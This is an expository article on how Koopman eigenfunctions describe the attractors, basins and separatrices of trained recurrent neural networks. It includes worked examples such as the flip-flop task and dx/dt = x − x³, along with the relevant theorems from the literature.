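# Koopman Eigenfunctions and the Attractor Structure of Trained Recurrent Networks

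## What are attractors, basins and Koopman eigenfunctions?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a hidden state, the vector of its units' activities, from each step to the next. Engineers use these networks for text and other sequential data, and neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks as models of brain circuits. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are correct, but it doesn't show how the network produces them. We can explain much of this by finding the states the network settles into without new input, and the boundaries between starting states that lead to different outcomes.

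Koopman eigenfunctions are a tool for studying attractors and basins. Each one assigns a number to every hidden state so that the number grows, shrinks or rotates at a constant rate as the network runs. The idea goes back to a 1931 paper by the mathematician Bernard Koopman, but its use on trained recurrent networks is recent.

### The network as a dynamical system

The update rule of a recurrent network has the form

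h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)),

where h is the hidden state, x is the input and the function F contains the trained weights. While the input varies, the map from one state to the next varies with it. If the input stays at a single value, the same map applies at every step, and the current state alone determines the whole future. The network's behaviour under this condition is its autonomous dynamics.

Each constant input gives a different autonomous system. In *Opening the Black Box* (2013), Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, specified by a constant input. For each input value, they found a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged, in the middle of the oscillation. Those fixed points did not exist without the input. A description of a network's attractors is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the input. When the inputs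 are brief pulses, the usual choice is zero, because the network has to retain information between pulses.

Some networks run in continuous time and follow a differential equation, dh/dt = f(h), instead of a step-by-step rule. Their fixed points are the states where f(h) = 0.

### Attractors and basins in the flip-flop task

The flip-flop task is a simple test of memory. In its one-bit form, the network has one input channel that carries only occasional short pulses of +1 or −1, and its output must show the sign of the last pulse until the next one arrives. According to *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026), the network needs stable fixed points with a nonlinear boundary between them to do this.

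An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and stay near. The simplest kind is a stable fixed point, a fixed point to which the network returns after any small push. An attractor can also be a closed loop around which the network cycles. A one-bit flip-flop typically has two stable fixed points, one for each sign it can remember. The basin of attraction of the "plus" point is the set of all states from which the network, without further input, ends up there. When the network is at the "plus" point, a pulse of −1 shifts its hidden state. If the shift carries the state into the other basin, the memory flips; otherwise the state returns to the "plus" point and the memory is unchanged.

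The surface between the two basins is the separatrix. It has one dimension fewer than the state space, so it is a curve in a network of two units and a 999-dimensional surface in a network of 1,000. The separatrix often contains a saddle, a fixed point that attracts along some directions and repels along others. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, trained a flip-flop network with two gated recurrent units and found two stable points and one saddle on the separatrix between them. A state exactly on the separatrix moves towards the saddle and stays there, while any displacement to either side, however small, sends it to one of the two memories. All the states that flow into a saddle make up its stable manifold, and Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection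 Problem*, note that this manifold often forms the boundary between basins.

### Fixed-point analysis

Running a network from many starting states and waiting will reveal its attractors, but saddles are harder to find. In UniReps' *Separatrix Locator*, an interactive explanation of Dabholkar and Barak's method, readers can try to click on a starting point that leads exactly to the saddle of a two-dimensional system, but hitting one is almost impossible.

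Sussillo and Barak got round this by searching for states where the network moves slowly. They defined a scalar speed function, which for a step-by-step network is

q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

with x held constant, and in continuous time is ½ |f(h)|². The function is zero at every fixed point, stable or not, and positive everywhere else. A standard optimiser can therefore slide downhill on q and arrive at a saddle as easily as at an attractor. Because q has many valleys, the search has to start from many states, usually ones that the network passes through while it performs its task.

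Linearising F around a fixed point shows whether the point is stable. The Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives of F with respect to the hidden state. A small displacement δ from the fixed point becomes approximately Jδ one step later, so it shrinks along directions whose eigenvalues have magnitude below 1 and grows along those with magnitude above 1. The point is stable if all the magnitudes are below 1, and a saddle if some are below and some above. In continuous time, displacements shrink where the real part of the eigenvalue is negative and grow where it is positive.

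Stability in this sense concerns the long run, so the state may move away from a stable fixed point before it returns. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026), which applies the method to a recurrent image classifier called the Continuous Thought Machine, reports fixed points where every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1 but J can still lengthen some displacements in a single step. It also found attracting fixed points in untrained copies of the network, so in that architecture their stability is not evidence of learning.

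The best-known result of fixed-point analysis comes from a three-bit flip-flop, which has three input channels and must store 2³ = 8 memories. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on this task and searched for fixed points starting from 600 states along its trajectories. They found 26. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. The other 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and the paths leaving each saddle along that direction led to different memories. To test whether the network used these saddles, they chose one transition between memories and gradually raised the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectories passed closer to the saddle and then crossed to the new memory.

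That test matters because a list of fixed points does not show which ones take part in the task. A hand-built two-bit flip-flop in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (2018) has 25 fixed points, but switching involves only 12: the 4 stable points and 8 saddles with one unstable direction each.

### Why linearisation is local

The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies linearising. It states that near a fixed point the full system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation, provided that no eigenvalue of J has magnitude exactly 1. This condition excludes line attractors, which are curves of fixed or nearly fixed states that a network can use to remember a graded quantity, such as how positive a review has been so far. Displacements along the curve neither grow nor shrink, so one eigenvalue is at or very near 1. Sussillo and Barak handled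 such cases by accepting slow points, where q is small but not zero. In a 100-unit network trained to average its last two input pulses, they found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points. The drift along the sheet was negligible over a trial of about 30 seconds, so they ran the network for 1,000 seconds to make it visible.

A more general limit is that linearisation holds only in some neighbourhood of the point, and the theorem does not give its size. A two-dimensional system that Sussillo and Barak used as an illustration makes the difficulty concrete:

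dh₁/dt = (1 − h₁²) h₂,  dh₂/dt = h₁/2 − h₂.

The system has attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle at the origin. The Jacobian at the saddle has eigenvalues of about 0.37 and −1.37, and its attracting direction is the line h₂ = −1.37 h₁, which approximates the separatrix well close to the origin. Farther away, the line can assign states to the wrong attractor. The state (1, −3) is on the same side of the line as (−1, −½), but it converges to (1, ½), because dh₁/dt = 0 at h₁ = 1, so h₁ stays at 1 while h₂ rises to ½. The true separatrix bends, and the Jacobian at the saddle is not enough to determine where.

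This is a practical problem for trained networks. As Dabholkar and Barak point out, inputs push the network's state in arbitrary directions, often far, and whether a push changes which attractor the state settles into depends on the boundary between basins.

### The Koopman operator and its eigenfunctions

Koopman's approach replaces the study of states with the study of functions of states. An observable is any scalar function g of the hidden state: the activity of one unit, the network's output, the squared distance from some point. With the input held constant and dropped from the notation, the Koopman operator K turns an observable into the value it will have one step later:

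(Kg)(h) = g(F(h)).

The operator is linear, however nonlinear F is. If g and k are observables, then K(ag + bk) = a Kg + b Kk, because adding two measurements and then advancing the state gives the same result as advancing the state and then adding them. The drawback, as *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (2021) explains, is that the operator acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions instead of a finite-dimensional state space.

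Linear operators have eigenvectors, and for K these are functions. A Koopman eigenfunction ψ satisfies

ψ(F(h)) = μ ψ(h),

so each step of the network multiplies its value by the same number μ, the eigenvalue, wherever the state happens to be. In continuous time the corresponding condition is

ψ(h(t)) = exp(λt) ψ(h(0)).

Differentiating with respect to time, and using the chain rule on the left, gives

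∇ψ(h) · f(h) = λ ψ(h).

Here ∇ψ is the gradient of ψ and f(h) is the velocity of the state, so the left-hand side is the rate at which ψ changes as the state moves. The equation applies at each state separately, so a computer can check it from ψ and f without computing whole trajectories.

If the steps have length Δt, the two eigenvalues are related by μ = exp(λΔt). (*Modern Koopman Theory* uses the letters the other way round.) The value of λ determines what ψ does along a trajectory:

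| λ | μ | Value of ψ along a trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| positive | greater than 1 | grows exponentially |
| negative | between 0 and 1 | decays exponentially |
| zero | 1 | stays constant |
| imaginary, iω | magnitude 1 | rotates in the complex plane, one turn per time 2π/ω |
| complex, a + iω | magnitude exp(aΔt) | rotates while its magnitude grows or decays at rate a |

An eigenfunction with negative λ measures how far the network still has to settle. At a fixed point f is zero, so the equation reduces to λψ = 0, and any eigenfunction that is finite there must vanish unless λ is zero. In *Koopman operator theory*, Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026) base a stability test on the link between negative real parts and functions that vanish on the attractor. When λ = 0, the eigenfunction stays constant along a trajectory, so it can label the basin where the trajectory started. When λ is positive,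 the value has to keep growing even as the state comes to rest, so the function cannot stay finite at the attractor. This property is useful in systems with several attractors.

Eigenvalues also give time constants. When |μ| is below 1, the magnitude of ψ falls to 1/e, about 37 percent, of its starting value in −1/ln|μ| steps. This is 9.5 steps for μ = 0.9, about 100 for 0.99 and about 1,000 for 0.999. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the same formula to Jacobian eigenvalues of a network trained on Yelp reviews, where one step is one token, roughly a word. The slowest pattern of activity had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100. The average review was about 175 words, so very few patterns could carry information from the start of a review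 to its end. Long time constants are sensitive to small errors in the eigenvalue. For example, estimating 0.995 instead of 0.99 doubles the time constant.

### A linear example

Linear networks show all of this in miniature. Let h(t+1) = A h(t) with

A = [[0.9, 0.2], [0, 0.5]],

so that the new h₁ is 0.9h₁ + 0.2h₂ and the new h₂ is 0.5h₂. Consider the observable φ₁ = h₁ + 0.5h₂. After one step it equals 0.9h₁ + 0.2h₂ + 0.25h₂ = 0.9(h₁ + 0.5h₂), so it is an eigenfunction with μ = 0.9. From the state (1, 2) the network moves to (1.3, 1), and φ₁ goes from 2 to 1.8. One more step gives (1.37, 0.5) and 1.62. The first unit's activity rises all the while, and the steady decay shows only in the right combination of the two units. A second eigenfunction is φ₂ = h₂, with μ = 0.5.

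The coefficients of φ₁, the row (1, 0.5), form a left eigenvector of A, meaning that multiplying A by this row from the left gives 0.9 times the row. Patyn and Deconinck (2024), in *A concise introduction to Koopman operator theory*, prove that every left eigenvector yields an eigenfunction in this way. The right eigenvectors are different objects. They are v₁ = (1, 0) for 0.9 and v₂ = (−0.5, 1) for 0.5, and they are the Koopman modes: directions in state space that the eigenfunctions weight. Any state is the sum

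h = φ₁(h) v₁ + φ₂(h) v₂,

which for (1, 2) reads 2(1, 0) + 2(−0.5, 1). An eigenfunction thus measures how much of a pattern is present, and the mode is the pattern itself. Confusing the two leads to errors here, because v₁ involves only the first unit while φ₁ depends on both. Someone who read off the slow component from the first unit alone would get 1 instead of 2.

Modes also depend on what one observes. If the network outputs only h₁, the two modes become the numbers 1 and −0.5, and the output after t steps from (1, 2) is 2 × 0.9ᵗ − 0.5ᵗ. The eigenvalues and eigenfunctions do not change. *Spectrum of the Koopman Operator, Spectral Expansions in Functional Spaces* (2017) makes this point for linear systems in general.

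The example connects to fixed-point analysis of nonlinear networks. Differentiating ψ(F(h)) = μψ(h) at a fixed point h* gives ∇ψ(h*)ᵀ J = μ ∇ψ(h*)ᵀ, where J is the Jacobian of F at h*. If the gradient is nonzero, it is a left eigenvector of J with eigenvalue μ. Linearisation therefore gives the eigenvalue and the slope of the eigenfunction at the fixed point, but not how the function curves away from that point, which carries the information about distant states.

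### Products of eigenfunctions

The product of two eigenfunctions is again an eigenfunction, and its λ is the sum of theirs. The proof takes one line:

ψ₁(h(t)) ψ₂(h(t)) = exp(λ₁t) ψ₁(h(0)) · exp(λ₂t) ψ₂(h(0)) = exp((λ₁ + λ₂)t) ψ₁(h(0)) ψ₂(h(0)).

The product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, and in discrete time its μ is the product of their μ values. In the linear example, φ₁φ₂ = (h₁ + 0.5h₂)h₂ goes from 4 to 1.8 in the first step, a factor of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This product is quadratic, so even a linear network has nonlinear eigenfunctions, and squares, cubes and mixed products give infinitely many more. *On the numerical approximation of the Perron-Frobenius and Koopman operator* (2015) plots the first eight nontrivial eigenfunctions for a map whose matrix has only two eigenvalues, 0.6 and 0.4.

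Very few independent processes can therefore produce a long list of Koopman eigenvalues. For example, an eigenvalue of 0.81 may belong to the square of the eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is 0.9. The rule also means that different eigenfunctions can share an eigenvalue. Multiplying ψ by any eigenfunction with λ = 0 leaves the eigenvalue unchanged, and a network with several basins has many such functions, since any function that is constant on each basin has λ = 0.

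## How does a network's attractor structure show in its eigenfunctions?

The Jacobian at a stable fixed point gives the eigenvalue of a Koopman eigenfunction and the eigenfunction's slope at that point. Under fairly mild conditions, these two determine the eigenfunction over the whole basin of attraction. Limit cycles, multiple attractors, line attractors and chaotic attractors each produce a different pattern of eigenvalues and eigenfunctions. The pattern also depends on which functions we accept as eigenfunctions, especially where we require them to be continuous. In this section, we assume constant input, and continuous time unless stated otherwise.

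### One stable fixed point

*Generic Properties of Koopman Eigenfunctions for Stable Fixed Points and Periodic Orbits* (Kvalheim, Hong and Revzen, 2020) defines a principal eigenfunction as a continuously differentiable eigenfunction on the basin that is zero at the fixed point and has a nonzero gradient there. The gradient condition excludes products such as ψ₁² and ψ₁ψ₂, whose gradients are zero at the fixed point. The gradient of a principal eigenfunction at the fixed point is a left eigenvector of the Jacobian, so if a network of n units has n distinct Jacobian eigenvalues, only n gradients are possible, up to constant factors.

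Whether a given left eigenvector has exactly one principal eigenfunction is a harder question, which Kvalheim and Revzen (2019), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Global Koopman Eigenfunctions for Stable Fixed Points*, answered. Suppose that the dynamics have k continuous derivatives and that all eigenvalues of the Jacobian have negative real parts. Let λ be the eigenvalue of the chosen left eigenvector. Exactly one eigenfunction with k continuous derivatives has that eigenvector as its gradient if two conditions hold:

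- **Spread.** The decay rate of λ is less than k times the slowest decay rate in the Jacobian.
- **Nonresonance.** λ is not the sum of between 2 and k of the Jacobian's eigenvalues, counting repetitions.

Small examples show what each condition prevents. In the system dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −2.5y, the function y is a principal eigenfunction with λ = −2.5. So is y + c|x|^2.5 for any constant c, because |x|^2.5 decays at the same rate and has zero slope at the origin. The extra term has only two continuous derivatives, so requiring three excludes it. If the second rate is 2 instead of 2.5, requiring more derivatives doesn't exclude the extra term, because y + cx² is infinitely differentiable for every c. This is a resonance, since −2 = (−1) + (−1). Resonance can also rule out smooth eigenfunctions. For dy/dt = −2y + x², the function y + x² ln|x| has λ = −2 and the same slope at the origin as y,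 but its second derivative in x is infinite at x = 0. No eigenfunction with that λ and slope has two continuous derivatives.

The slowest principal eigenfunction, which matters most for memory, avoids these problems. Both conditions hold automatically with k = 2, because the sum of any two eigenvalues corresponds to decay at least twice as fast as the slowest one. The theorem also gives a way to compute this eigenfunction. We run the network for a time t, evaluate the linear approximation w·(h − h*) at the resulting state, where w is the left eigenvector and h* the fixed point, and multiply by exp(−λt). The result converges to the eigenfunction as t grows. Faster eigenfunctions may need a more accurate starting approximation, because the factor exp(−λt) magnifies the approximation's errors.

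Kvalheim and colleagues showed that the conditions hold for typical smooth systems with a stable fixed point, in the sense that the systems satisfying them form an open and dense set. But training does not choose systems at random. Training for graded memory pushes eigenvalues towards zero, and a line attractor violates the assumption that every eigenvalue has a negative real part. For networks that run in steps, the theorem also requires the update to have a smooth inverse. A trained network's update may have no inverse, because it may send two hidden states to the same next state.

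For typical smooth systems, Kvalheim and colleagues also list every infinitely differentiable eigenfunction on the basin. Each is a finite sum of products of principal eigenfunctions and their complex conjugates. The corresponding eigenvalues are therefore sums of Jacobian eigenvalues. Information about the basin's shape is in the eigenfunctions, not in these eigenvalues.

*Global stability analysis using the eigenfunctions of the Koopman operator* (Mauroy and Mezić, 2014) gives a test for whether a locally stable fixed point attracts a whole region. The region must be connected and compact, trajectories must never leave it, and the Jacobian at the fixed point must have n distinct eigenvalues with negative real parts. The point then attracts the whole region if and only if n eigenfunctions exist there with continuous first derivatives, distinct eigenvalues with negative real parts, and nonzero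 gradients at the point. If the region extends past the edge of the basin, at least one of the eigenfunctions cannot meet these conditions. A state just inside the edge takes a long time T to come near the fixed point, so the magnitude of some eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ must be larger at that state than near the fixed point by a factor of exp(|Re λ|T). This magnitude grows without limit towards the edge because T does.

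The level sets of |ψ| for the slowest principal eigenfunction are the isostables, sets of states that approach the attractor together. In the linear example with φ₁ = h₁ + 0.5h₂ and μ = 0.9, the states (1, 2) and (2, 0) are on the same isostable because φ₁ = 2 at both, although their distances from the origin are 2.24 and 2. After ten steps, they have moved to (0.696, 0.002) and (0.697, 0). Isostables thus group states by remaining settling time, and doubling |ψ| adds ln 2/|λ| to that time.

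### Limit cycles

When a network settles into a repeating loop, its phase is how far around the loop it is. For an attracting cycle of period τ with smooth dynamics, Kvalheim and colleagues report that a smooth eigenfunction with λ = 2πi/τ exists on the basin and is unique up to a constant factor. Its magnitude is the same everywhere, and its angle tracks the phase, advancing one full turn per period. Its powers are also eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues 4πi/τ, 6πi/τ and so on. In a network that updates in discrete steps and has a 20-step cycle, the eigenvalue corresponding to 2πi/τ is μ = exp(2πi/20), which lies on the unit circle at 18 degrees.

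The level sets of the angle are isochrons. All states on an isochron end up at the same place on the cycle at the same time. An example from Monfared, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *On the algebra of Koopman eigenfunctions and on some of their infinities*, makes this concrete. With their parameters set to 1, the equations in polar coordinates are

dr/dt = r − r³,  dθ/dt = 1 + (r − 1) = r.

The circle r = 1 attracts every state except the origin, and a state on it moves at one radian per unit time. States inside the circle rotate more slowly, so they lose ground while they approach it. The eigenfunction with λ = i accounts for the delay. Its angle is

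Θ = θ − ln((1 + r)/r),

which increases at exactly rate 1 from any starting point. At r = 0.5 the logarithm is 1.099, and on the cycle it is 0.693. A state that starts at radius 0.5 therefore ends up in step with a state that starts on the cycle 0.405 radians, or about 23 degrees, behind it.

Whether the cycle is stable depends on its Floquet exponents, the rates at which small displacements from the cycle grow or shrink, averaged over one turn. Mauroy and Mezić point out that stability can't be determined from the imaginary eigenvalues. A cycle in n dimensions has n − 1 Floquet exponents besides the zero exponent for displacements along the cycle. These n − 1 exponents replace the Jacobian's eigenvalues in the theorems on principal eigenfunctions. In the example the exponent is −2, and |1 − r²|/r² is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue −2. It is zero on the cycle and infinite at the origin,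 where the network has an unstable fixed point.

### Two attractors, worked in full

The radial equation in that example is also the simplest model of a one-bit memory if we let the variable take both signs:

dx/dt = x − x³.

Here x is the state, not an input. The fixed points are −1, 0 and 1. The derivative of the right-hand side is 1 − 3x², which equals −2 at ±1 and 1 at 0, so ±1 are attractors and 0 is unstable. The point 0 is the separatrix between their basins and corresponds to a saddle in higher dimensions.

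An eigenfunction must satisfy ψ′(x)(x − x³) = λψ(x). Dividing and splitting the fraction gives

ψ′/ψ = λ/(x − x³) = λ [1/x + x/(1 − x²)],

and integrating gives

ln|ψ| = λ [ln|x| − ½ ln|1 − x²|] + constant.

On each interval between fixed points, |ψ| is therefore a constant times (|x|/√|1 − x²|) raised to the power λ. For λ = 1 we can choose signs so that ψ passes smoothly through the separatrix:

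ψ(x) = x/√|1 − x²|.

At x = 0.5, ψ is 0.5/√0.75 = 0.577. One time unit later, it is e times as large, or 1.569. Between the attractors, the formula inverts to x = ψ/√(1 + ψ²), which gives the solution of the nonlinear equation at that time, x = 0.843.

Raising |ψ| to the power −2 gives the eigenfunction |1 − x²|/x², with λ = −2. Along the trajectory from x = 0.5, it starts at 3 and falls to 3e⁻² ≈ 0.406 after one time unit, which agrees with its value at x = 0.843. On the basin x > 0, the signed version (1 − x²)/x² = x⁻² − 1 is the principal eigenfunction of the attractor at 1. The sign of x never changes along a trajectory, so sign(x) is an eigenfunction with λ = 0.

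| Eigenfunction | λ | At the separatrix | At the attractors | At x = 0.5 | One time unit later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/√\|1 − x²\| | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0.577 | 1.569 |
| \|1 − x²\|/x² | −2 | infinite | 0 | 3 | 0.406 |
| sign(x) | 0 | jumps | 1 and −1 | 1 | 1 |

The first function locates the separatrix as its zero set. It also shows how long a decision takes near the separatrix, with each tenfold reduction in distance adding ln 10 ≈ 2.3 time units. The second function measures how far a state has to settle, and the third identifies the memory.

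The infinities are unavoidable. With positive λ, the function keeps growing while the state comes to rest. Bakker, Ramachandran and Rosenthal (2020), in *Learning Bounded Koopman Observables*, proved that a bounded eigenfunction with negative λ must be zero on every trajectory that emerges from a fixed point. Otherwise, its value would grow without limit as we follow the trajectory back in time. In dx/dt = x − x³, every state strictly between an attractor and the separatrix is on such a trajectory, so a bounded eigenfunction with λ = −2 is zero throughout the region where the network makes its decision.

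We can also use the worked example to check the limit formula for principal eigenfunctions. Starting from x = 0.5, the linear approximation x − 1 multiplied by exp(2t) is −1.158 after one time unit and −1.492 after three, and it approaches −1.5. This is the expected limit because x⁻² − 1 has slope −2 at the attractor, so the limit should be −½ times its value at x = 0.5, which is 3.

### Continuing an eigenfunction past an infinity

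An eigenfunction anchored at one attractor can become infinite at the edge of its basin, so describing a whole network seems to require a separate function for each basin. Monfared and colleagues propose a way to join these functions. Where an eigenfunction becomes infinite, a negative power of it goes to zero, and that power is also an eigenfunction. In the worked example, we start with x⁻² − 1 near the attractor at 1 and follow it towards the separatrix. Before it becomes too large, we raise it to the power −½, which gives x/√(1 − x²). This function is smooth at 0, so we carry it across to negative x and convert back, which gives |1 − x²|/x² on both sides with the same constant factor.

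To do this with data, they take logarithms. If ψ₁ and ψ₂ have eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂ and one is a power of the other, then

ln|ψ₁| = (λ₁/λ₂) ln|ψ₂|,

up to an additive constant if their scales differ. The relation is linear, so least squares can find the ratio. They tested the idea on dx/dt = (x − 2)(x − 3), which has a stable point at 2 and an unstable one at 3. The eigenfunctions (x − 2)/(x − 3) and (x − 3)/(x − 2) have λ = −1 and λ = 1, and each is zero where the other is infinite. Using combinations of Gaussian bumps, they fitted eigenfunctions separately around each fixed point and matched the logarithms between 2.25 and 2.75. The match was good. A single fit to data from the whole interval gave very poor eigenfunctions, and even the separate fits produced several spurious ones, which the authors had to discard before matching.

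In two dimensions the infinities lie along curves. Monfared and colleagues plot eigenfunctions for a system with two stable points and a saddle, in which the slower eigenfunction of the stable points, with λ = −1/8, becomes infinite along the curved separatrix. The faster one, with λ = −1, stays finite there. The system is a distorted copy of

dy₁/dt = −(y₁ − ¼)(y₁ + ¼)y₁,  dy₂/dt = −y₂,

and they obtained its eigenfunctions from formulas, not from data. Joining them is also harder than in one dimension. The saddle has eigenvalues 1/16 and −1, so the 16th power of the first eigenfunction times the second has λ = 0 and varies within each basin. We can multiply any eigenfunction by any function of this product without changing its eigenvalue, and a single ratio of logarithms can't settle which version to use. For limit cycles, the authors work out an explicit map between trajectories inside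 and outside the cycle in the polar example, and they describe the general problem as current research. The method has therefore shown that continuation can work in one dimension, but not yet that it can recover an unknown separatrix in a trained network.

### Why the function space decides the answer

The eigenvalues of a nonlinear system depend on which functions we allow. In dx/dt = x − x³, the function |x/√|1 − x²|| raised to any power a is an eigenfunction with λ = a, and a can be complex. Without further conditions, every number is an eigenvalue. Requiring continuity or smoothness removes most of them:

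| Condition on the eigenfunction | Eigenvalues | Independent functions with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | every complex number | 7 |
| Continuous within each basin | 0 and all numbers with negative real part | 2 |
| Infinitely differentiable within each basin | 0, −2, −4, −6, … | 2 |
| Continuous on the whole interval from −1 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

The seven functions in the first row correspond to the system's seven trajectories, which are the three fixed points and the four intervals they separate. A function with λ = 0 can take any value on each trajectory. Only the constant function remains in the last row.

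Mauroy and Mezić prove a general version of the second row for systems with one globally stable attractor. In these systems, a continuous eigenfunction cannot have an eigenvalue with a positive real part. If the real part is negative, the eigenfunction is zero on the attractor. If the real part is zero, the eigenfunction describes the motion on the attractor.

Continuity at the attractor also makes eigenfunctions with λ = 0 constant on each basin. Bakker and colleagues give the argument for a fixed point. The function keeps its initial value along a trajectory, and the trajectory converges to the fixed point, so by continuity the initial value must equal the value at the fixed point. The same holds for a limit cycle, because a trajectory on the cycle visits every point of it, so the function has one value on the whole cycle. Every function with λ = 0 is then a weighted sum of indicator functions,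 each equal to 1 on one basin and 0 on the others, and the number of linearly independent functions equals the number of attractors.

Without the condition, the count becomes meaningless. The system dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −2y has a single attractor, yet y/x² and any function of it are constant along every trajectory with x ≠ 0. Unless it is constant everywhere, such a function takes different values on different trajectories in the same basin, so it has no limit at the origin, which all these trajectories approach.

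A three-bit flip-flop with eight stable memories and no other attractors has eight independent eigenfunctions with λ = 0. One possible set is the eight indicator functions. Another consists of the three functions that give the stored sign on each channel, their products, and the constant function 1. A numerical method that finds λ = 0 eight times may return either set, or any mixture of them, so a single computed function need not correspond to a single memory.

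An indicator function has to jump at the separatrix. Bakker and colleagues prove that an eigenfunction with λ = 0 is discontinuous whenever it takes different values at two isolated fixed points. A neural network or a polynomial is continuous, so it can only approximate the jump with a steep slope.

### Line attractors

The count of attractors relies on each attractor having a trajectory that comes close to every part of it. Line attractors don't have one, because each point on the line is at rest. Let R(h) be the resting point that the network reaches from state h. Moving along the trajectory does not change where it ends, so R(h(t)) = R(h(0)). For any function g it follows that

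g(R(h(t))) = g(R(h(0))),

and g(R(h)) is an eigenfunction with λ = 0.

One example is the linear network with the update h₁ → h₁ + 0.5h₂ and h₂ → 0.5h₂. From (1, 2) it moves to (2, 1), then to (2.5, 0.5), and it approaches (3, 0). The sum h₁ + h₂ stays at 3, and the resting point is (h₁ + h₂, 0). The sum, its square, its cosine and its sign all have μ = 1. The first three are continuous and vary within a single connected basin. When the attractors are separate points, a continuous function with μ = 1 cannot vary within a connected basin. This distinguishes memory stored along a line of resting points from memory stored in separate points, although both have the eigenvalue λ = 0 more than once.

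In trained networks the state usually drifts slightly along the line, which changes the exact result. Suppose the position s along the line decays towards one fixed point by a factor of 0.999 per step. The functions s, s² and s³ then have μ = 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997, and higher powers continue the sequence. As the drift weakens, the sequence moves towards 1. A network with a few strongly attracting points instead has μ = 1 once for each attractor, followed by a gap. Distinguishing the two patterns in this example requires estimating eigenvalues to within about 0.001.

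Some fixed points attract nearby trajectories, but not at an exponential rate. For dx/dt = −x³, the Jacobian at 0 is zero, so there is no principal eigenfunction with negative λ. Mauroy and Mezić give the continuous eigenfunction exp(−1/(2x²)), which has λ = −1 and whose derivatives all vanish at the fixed point. Replacing the 1 in the numerator with any positive number c gives another eigenfunction, with λ = −c. The Jacobian does not determine a decay rate, and the eigenvalues from a finite fit can suggest several exponential rates even though the system has no such rate.

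### Chaotic attractors

On a chaotic attractor, nearby trajectories separate and the network gradually loses information about where it started. Many chaotic systems are mixing, which means that the correlation between an observable's present and later values decays to zero. A nonconstant eigenfunction with |μ| = 1 would prevent this, because its value only rotates and so stays perfectly predictable. Tantet, Lucarini and Dijkstra (2018), in *Resonances in a Chaotic Attractor Crisis of the Lorenz Flow*, cite the corresponding classical result for the transfer operator, the counterpart of the Koopman operator that acts on probability densities. When the motion on the attractor is mixing, this operator's only eigenvalue on the unit circle is 1.

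The rest of the spectrum is then continuous. It is a range of values with no true eigenfunctions among the functions considered, only functions that satisfy the eigenfunction equation as closely as we like. A numerical method still produces isolated values in this case, because it works with a finite matrix, which always has eigenvalues. According to Mauroy and Mezić, the continuous part describes motion on the attractor and carries no information about the attractor's stability.

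Tantet and colleagues' numerical experiments support that separation. They varied a parameter of the Lorenz equations, a standard three-variable model of convection, towards the value of about 24.06 at which its chaotic set stops attracting. The decay rates that describe the approach to the attractor went to zero, as expected, but the rates at which correlations die out on the attractor did not indicate the coming change. Tantet and colleagues estimated the approach rates from many short trajectories started throughout the state space and the correlation rates from one long trajectory. A recording that stays on the attractor would therefore not have revealed the coming change.

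### Can one linear system contain several attractors?

Many applications of Koopman theory involve finding a vector of observables z = F(h) that exactly obeys a linear equation dz/dt = Az, in addition to individual eigenfunctions. If F is one-to-one, each z comes from only one hidden state, so we can recover the whole nonlinear trajectory from the linear one. Such a map can exist even for a system with several isolated equilibria, which are fixed points with no others nearby. *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria* (Arathoon and Kvalheim, 2023) constructs smooth systems in every dimension above 1 that have a smooth one-to-one map of this kind and any chosen finite number of isolated equilibria. This disproved a frequent claim in the literature that no system with several isolated equilibria could have such a map. The map can also include the original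 state variables among its components.

Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, identified conditions under which the claim is correct. They work with ω-limit sets, the sets of states to which a trajectory keeps coming arbitrarily close as time goes to infinity. Attracting fixed points and cycles are ω-limit sets, and so are saddles, because trajectories on the separatrix end there. Let X be a region in which any two states can be joined by a continuous path, and from which no trajectory escapes. The theorem assumes that:

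1. F is continuous on X and maps the system into one with closed basins, meaning that the limit of a sequence of states with the same ω-limit set also has that ω-limit set. Every finite-dimensional linear system has this property.
2. Every trajectory stays within a compact subset of X, so that it neither runs off to infinity nor approaches a missing edge.
3. The number of ω-limit sets is finite or countably infinite.

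The conclusion is that F maps all the ω-limit sets to the same set. If there is more than one, F cannot be one-to-one.

In the worked example, dx/dt = x − x³, the states 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on all converge to 1, so their images under F must converge to F(1) in the linear system. The set of states that converge to F(1) in the linear system is closed, so the image of their limit, F(0), must also converge to F(1). But 0 is a fixed point, so F(0) is fixed too, and therefore F(0) = F(1). The same argument from the left gives F(0) = F(−1). The fixed points can stay distinct in the nonlinear system because the basins of 1 and −1 are open, so states arbitrarily close to the separatrix can converge to 1 even though the separatrix itself does not. For the general case, Liu and colleagues use a theorem of Sierpiński's, which implies that a path-connected set cannot be divided into two or more disjoint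 nonempty closed sets if there are at most countably many of them.

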